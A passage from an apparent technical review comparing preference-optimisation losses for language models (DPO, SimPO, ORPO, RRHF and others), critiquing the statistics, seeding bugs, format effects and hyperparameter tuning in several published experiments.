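| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Researchers usually call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which produces a false alarm in one out of 20 tests when there is no real difference. With 19 tests, about one false alarm is likely even if no variant differs from DPO. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives $0.05/19\approx0.0026$. At this threshold, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse.

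Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point. The table doesn't support the second claim. ORPO's advantage over DPO has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points before the correction, so the data are compatible with a useful gain, but five runs were too few to establish one.

Li also states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Given the spread in the table, the chance is roughly 10% for a single comparison and about 1% after the correction. The experiment found that none of the variants significantly beat DPO, but this doesn't establish that none of them is better.

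Two of the variants, CPO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), resemble RRHF in including an imitation term and using no reference model. Both had higher average scores than DPO. The hinge version, which keeps DPO's reference model but has a loss shaped more like RRHF's ranking term, scored level with DPO. So this experiment provides no evidence that a loss of RRHF's general type must be worse at mathematics, although it did not test the effect of RRHF's lack of a margin.

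### How large a gap has to be

DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points makes it possible to estimate how large a difference has to be before it stands out from seed noise. If two methods have the same spread $s$ and each has $n$ runs, the gap between their averages is significant when it exceeds

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is a cut-off that depends on the number of runs and the threshold. For five runs each and a threshold of 0.05, $t$ is 2.31, so the gap must exceed $2.31\times2.27\times\sqrt{0.4}$, or 3.3 points. The other figures are calculated the same way.

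| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap, one comparison | Smallest significant gap, 19 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 points | 12.4 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

A true difference equal to the figure in the table would still be missed about half the time, because the measured difference is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it. With five runs of each method, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4.6 points. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same reliability would take about 80 runs of each method.

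Most papers report one run per method. If the standard deviation between runs were known to be 2.27 points, a gap between two single runs would have to exceed 6.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The 2.27 figure comes from one small model on one mathematics test, so it is only a rough guide for chat benchmarks. Even with that much noise, DPO's average lead of 5 points over RRHF across the four settings of the SimPO comparison would be about three times its standard error.

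The standard deviation of 2.27 comes from only five runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.5. When Li trained DPO three more times on the same model and task, the runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, with a reported standard deviation of 0.61. (Li divides by the number of runs; the usual formula for a sample gives 0.75.) Chance alone could explain why this is lower than 2.27. Li also suggests that DPO is less stable at 3B, where the standard deviation was 2.01, but that figure comes from only two runs.

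Li made the extra runs because of a bug. The framework is built on PyTorch, a software library whose component for ordering the training examples uses a seed of zero unless the developer passes it another one, which the framework never did. DPO therefore scored exactly 51.18% three times in a row, even though the seed had been changed. These were the same run repeated, so the standard deviation of zero was not evidence of stability. After the fix, all three DPO runs and all three SimPO runs scored below the originals, with SimPO averaging 38.7% instead of 43.4%.

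The bug may also affect the comparison of 20 losses. Li reports that 12 of them each ended with the same training loss in all five runs, yet accuracy varied across runs for all 20. Identical training should have given identical accuracy, because the models answered at a sampling temperature of 0. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the 2.27 may include variation from something other than the seed.

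Training loss was a poor predictor of quality. One variant, SPPO, diverged to a loss of 84 but still scored 52.6%, nearly 3 points above DPO.

### A ranking that reversed with model size

Li trained five methods on Qwen models of four sizes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K under strict marking, which requires the answer to be in the expected format.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
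| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. It trailed DPO by 10.4 points at 1.5B and led it by 2.0 at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, but LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it is probably not the cause.

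The reversal largely disappears under flexible marking, which accepts answers in other formats. At 7B, DPO then scores 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and supervised fine-tuning 80.3%. SimPO falls from first place to fourth, 4 points behind DPO. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal, and it appears to account for most of it.

SimPO's 2-point lead under strict marking is also small for a test of 1,319 problems, where the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point. Li repeated the 7B runs of DPO and SimPO before fixing the seeding bug, so it is unknown how much their scores would vary from run to run.

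Format distorts the 3B results even more. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% under flexible marking. After training, the flexible scores were 44.3% for supervised fine-tuning, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. Training made the models much worse at getting the right number, even though DPO and supervised fine-tuning appeared to improve under strict marking. The 3B results are therefore of little use for ranking the methods.

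SimPO's settings may also explain its poor results on small models. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of $\gamma=0.5$. SimPO multiplies the gap in average log-probability per token by $\beta$ before comparing it with $\gamma$, so the gap has to reach $0.5/0.1=5$ to meet the margin. The preferred response would have to be about 148 times as probable per token as the other one, which is hardly possible for two plausible solutions to a mathematics problem. SimPO therefore keeps training on every pair with almost the same strength, even those the policy already ranks correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly used a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 0.5, a tenth of Li's, following the SimPO paper's recommendation.

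Gorbatovski and colleagues also tuned the ratio, but their results on mathematics do not show the reversal. They trained the base versions of Qwen 2.5 on 52,864 pairs of mathematics solutions. On GSM8K, DPO scored 83.0% and SimPO 78.9% at 7B, and at 14B they scored 87.3% and 85.9%. SimPO's best $\beta$ was 20 at both sizes, the highest value tested and 200 times the value Li used. Although the data and starting models differ from Li's, these results make it hard to believe that SimPO overtakes DPO at 7B as a general rule.

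The low score of supervised fine-tuning at 7B is similarly hard to interpret because the comparison changes both the loss and the data. Li's supervised fine-tuning used GSM8K's own solutions, while the preference methods used solutions the models had generated. In earlier experiments, models often learned more from their own correct solutions than from those of people or stronger models. Fine-tuning Qwen on its own correct solutions would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the data. It would also have tested something close to a round of ReST.

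### Differences that vanished on other tests

Li then tested some of the 1.5B models on the harder problems of MATH. This comparison includes SGRPO, a form of GRPO that had the best GSM8K score at this size.

| Training at 1.5B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

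The spread shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54. With 5,000 MATH problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order in the last column could be due to chance. On three general reasoning tests, the trained models' average scores stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

Li takes this to mean that the choice of method matters mainly on the task the model was trained for, especially when the answer needs a particular format. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training was too short to change much beyond the format. The listed settings imply about 150 updates, if each small batch held one prompt. An experiment that short can't show whether DPO and the other methods would also score about the same on MATH after training on MATH.

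### What tuning changed

Li used the published default settings for the DPO variants and argues that tuning them would probably not change the conclusion. The experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues make this claim doubtful.

They put all eight methods through the same two stages. In the chat experiments, the models first trained on up to 207,865 conversations and then on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Most of the methods already worked this way, but two did not. ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) normally combine imitation and preference learning in one stage and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation into the supervised stage and added $\beta$ to the preference loss. For ORPO, this gives

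$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_w)-\beta\,r(y_l)\big),\qquad r(y)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the response's average probability per token, taken as a geometric mean. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the preference part of the original ORPO. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the response: a value of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1.

Tuning $\beta$ raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and by 43.4 for ASFT. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains were 3.5 and 8.3 points. After tuning, all eight methods beat the reference summaries on the Reddit task between 87% and 93% of the time, so ASFT's gain there is several times larger than any difference between the tuned methods.

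DPO also needed tuning. Its best $\beta$ was 0.05 for summaries, 0.01 for chat with the 3B Llama model, 0.003 for chat with the 8B model, and 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen 7B. These values differ by a factor of more than 30, so the common default of 0.1 can be far from the best. The SimPO comparison tried no $\beta$ below 0.01 for DPO, so it may have understated DPO's lead over RRHF.

Picking the best of many runs also inflates the result. Suppose every configuration of a method is equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about the benchmark's measurement error. The best of 7 runs will then score about 1.1 points above the true average, and the best of 24 about 1.6 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe trying 24 configurations of ORPO with the 8B model and 7 of SimPO. The extra runs would give ORPO an expected advantage of 0.5 points, nearly as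 large as its lead of 0.6.

To check for lucky runs, they also averaged the three best configurations of each method. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Type of loss | 3B, best run | 8B, best run | 8B, average of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
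| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% |

ORPO had the best single run with the 8B model but the lowest three-run average of the four pairwise methods. Its best three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for DPO, so ORPO depends more on finding the right settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues observed that methods with a reference model were generally less likely to lose quality at poor settings, although the reference model did not raise the best score. RRHF has no reference model, so it would need more careful tuning than DPO if the same pattern holds.

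Spangher and colleagues searched the same three-by-three-by-three grid for each method, with learning rates of $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. Using the same grid does not necessarily make the comparison fair. Most methods did best at $10^{-7}$, the lowest value, including DPO in all three of its experiments, so an even lower learning rate might have worked better. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each method works when the learning rate is too high.

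Some of those runs also earned high rewards while producing useless text. When asked for a summary, one model repeated the word fragment "increa" over and over. A search that selects runs by reward alone could pick such a policy, so the team first filtered the runs by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Among the tuned 8B models, the type of loss made the clearest difference. A *pairwise* loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two responses. A *pointwise* loss has a separate term for each response, and pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down whatever the gap between them:

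$$\text{pairwise: }\;\phi(r_w-r_l)\qquad\qquad\text{pointwise: }\;\psi_+(r_w)+\psi_-(r_l)$$

All four pairwise methods scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than all four pointwise methods, with averages of 27.7% and 22.6%. If the pairwise and pointwise labels were unrelated to quality, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70 (p = 0.014). Uneven tuning does not explain it, since the pointwise methods had at least as many configurations. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, and with Qwen 14B on mathematics. The gap was only 0.5 points for the 3B model on chat, and the two groups performed about equally on summaries and with Qwen 7B.

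Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to *prompt-specific bias*, the average score a policy gives to all the responses to one prompt. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 5 and 4 on one prompt, and −1 and −2 on another. The averages are 4.5 and −1.5, but the gap is 1 in both cases. The table shows how strongly two losses push the scores up or down, with $\beta=1$.

| Scores, preferred and rejected | DPO's logistic loss on the gap | ASFT's pointwise loss |
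|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | +0.27, −0.27 | +0.01, −0.98 |
| −1 and −2 | +0.27, −0.27 | +0.73, −0.12 |

The pairwise loss treats the two prompts identically, and its gradients on the response scores sum to zero. The pointwise loss lowers the total score on the first prompt and raises it on the second. This trains the model to remove a difference between the prompts that doesn't affect which response ranks higher. A model with limited capacity may then have less capacity left to correct the pairs it still ranks wrongly.

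They tested this on a small artificial task, training networks with one to eight hidden units a thousand times each. Without bias in the data, both types of loss gave equal accuracy at every size. With bias, pairwise losses gave higher accuracy for networks with three units. The difference disappeared above four units, when the network could both remove the bias and rank the pairs.

The explanation is plausible but loose, because it predicts a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, and there is no independent way to identify those tasks. Measurements on the real 8B model fit the explanation, but those on the 3B model were mixed.

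DPO is purely pairwise. RRHF's ranking loss is also pairwise, but its imitation term is not. Gorbatovski and colleagues studied pointwise losses that train the model to lower the probability of rejected responses. ReST never does this, so their results don't show how ReST would compare.

### Imitation during and instead of comparison

The ORPO experiment provides some evidence about RRHF's imitation term. It compares Llama 3.1 8B models trained on UltraFeedback with and without a separate supervised stage, and with and without an imitation term during preference training. All scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

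| Procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, with the imitation term | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Supervised stage first, then the loss with the imitation term | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Supervised stage first, then the loss without it | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% after the same supervised stage. Removing the imitation term from ORPO's second stage raised its win rate by 10.7 points and brought it level with DPO. Meng and colleagues found a drop of about the same size when they added the term to SimPO. RRHF includes such a term by design, so it would probably do better on chat if imitation were a separate stage.

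The size of the drop in performance is uncertain. The preference term had a weight of at most 1, and 1 worked best for the one-stage versions, so a higher weight might have reduced the drop. On Li's mathematics problems, ORPO had the highest average of the 20 loss functions. Imitation seems to help more when the preferred response is a correct solution than when it is only the better of two chat replies.

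The supervised stage does not need much data. With 10% of the conversations, or about 21,000, the methods reached at least 95% of the win rate they achieved with the full set. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, which again favours methods with a reference model. These are percentages of the demonstrations, not of the preference pairs.

Spangher and colleagues provide the closest comparison to ReST, with a policy that imitates the best of two, four or eight responses. Their online DPO collects new preferences during training, so both methods use a reward model and fresh samples. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred each policy's response to the supervised model's.

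| Method | Reddit summaries | HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of n | 68% | 58% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO and best-of-n imitation tied on summaries, but DPO led by 11 points on dialogue. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the standard error of that lead is at most about 5 points. In RSO's experiments, training on new samples with DPO's loss also worked better than imitation, but there the lead was clear on summaries too. ReST's repeated filtering might narrow the gap, but the best-of-n runs did not test this.

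SLiC did no better than the supervised model on either task. Spangher and colleagues tried no weight below 0.5 for its imitation term, and given the results with ORPO, that weight is a likely cause.

All of these figures are less reliable because the judge is 70% accurate, according to Spangher and colleagues. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that always gave the better response would win only 70% of the time, and DPO's 69% would mean it was nearly perfect. That is not credible, so the mistakes probably depend on the kind of response and may favour some methods over others. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, best-of-n imitation was 2 points ahead of DPO on summaries and 15 points behind on dialogue.

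The best value listed for DPO's own regularisation weight is zero in two of the three experiments. Setting $\beta$ to zero in the standard DPO loss would remove its gradient, so the policy would learn nothing. The weight must therefore do something else in this implementation, and the "DPO" in the table may differ from the standard method in other ways besides using new samples.
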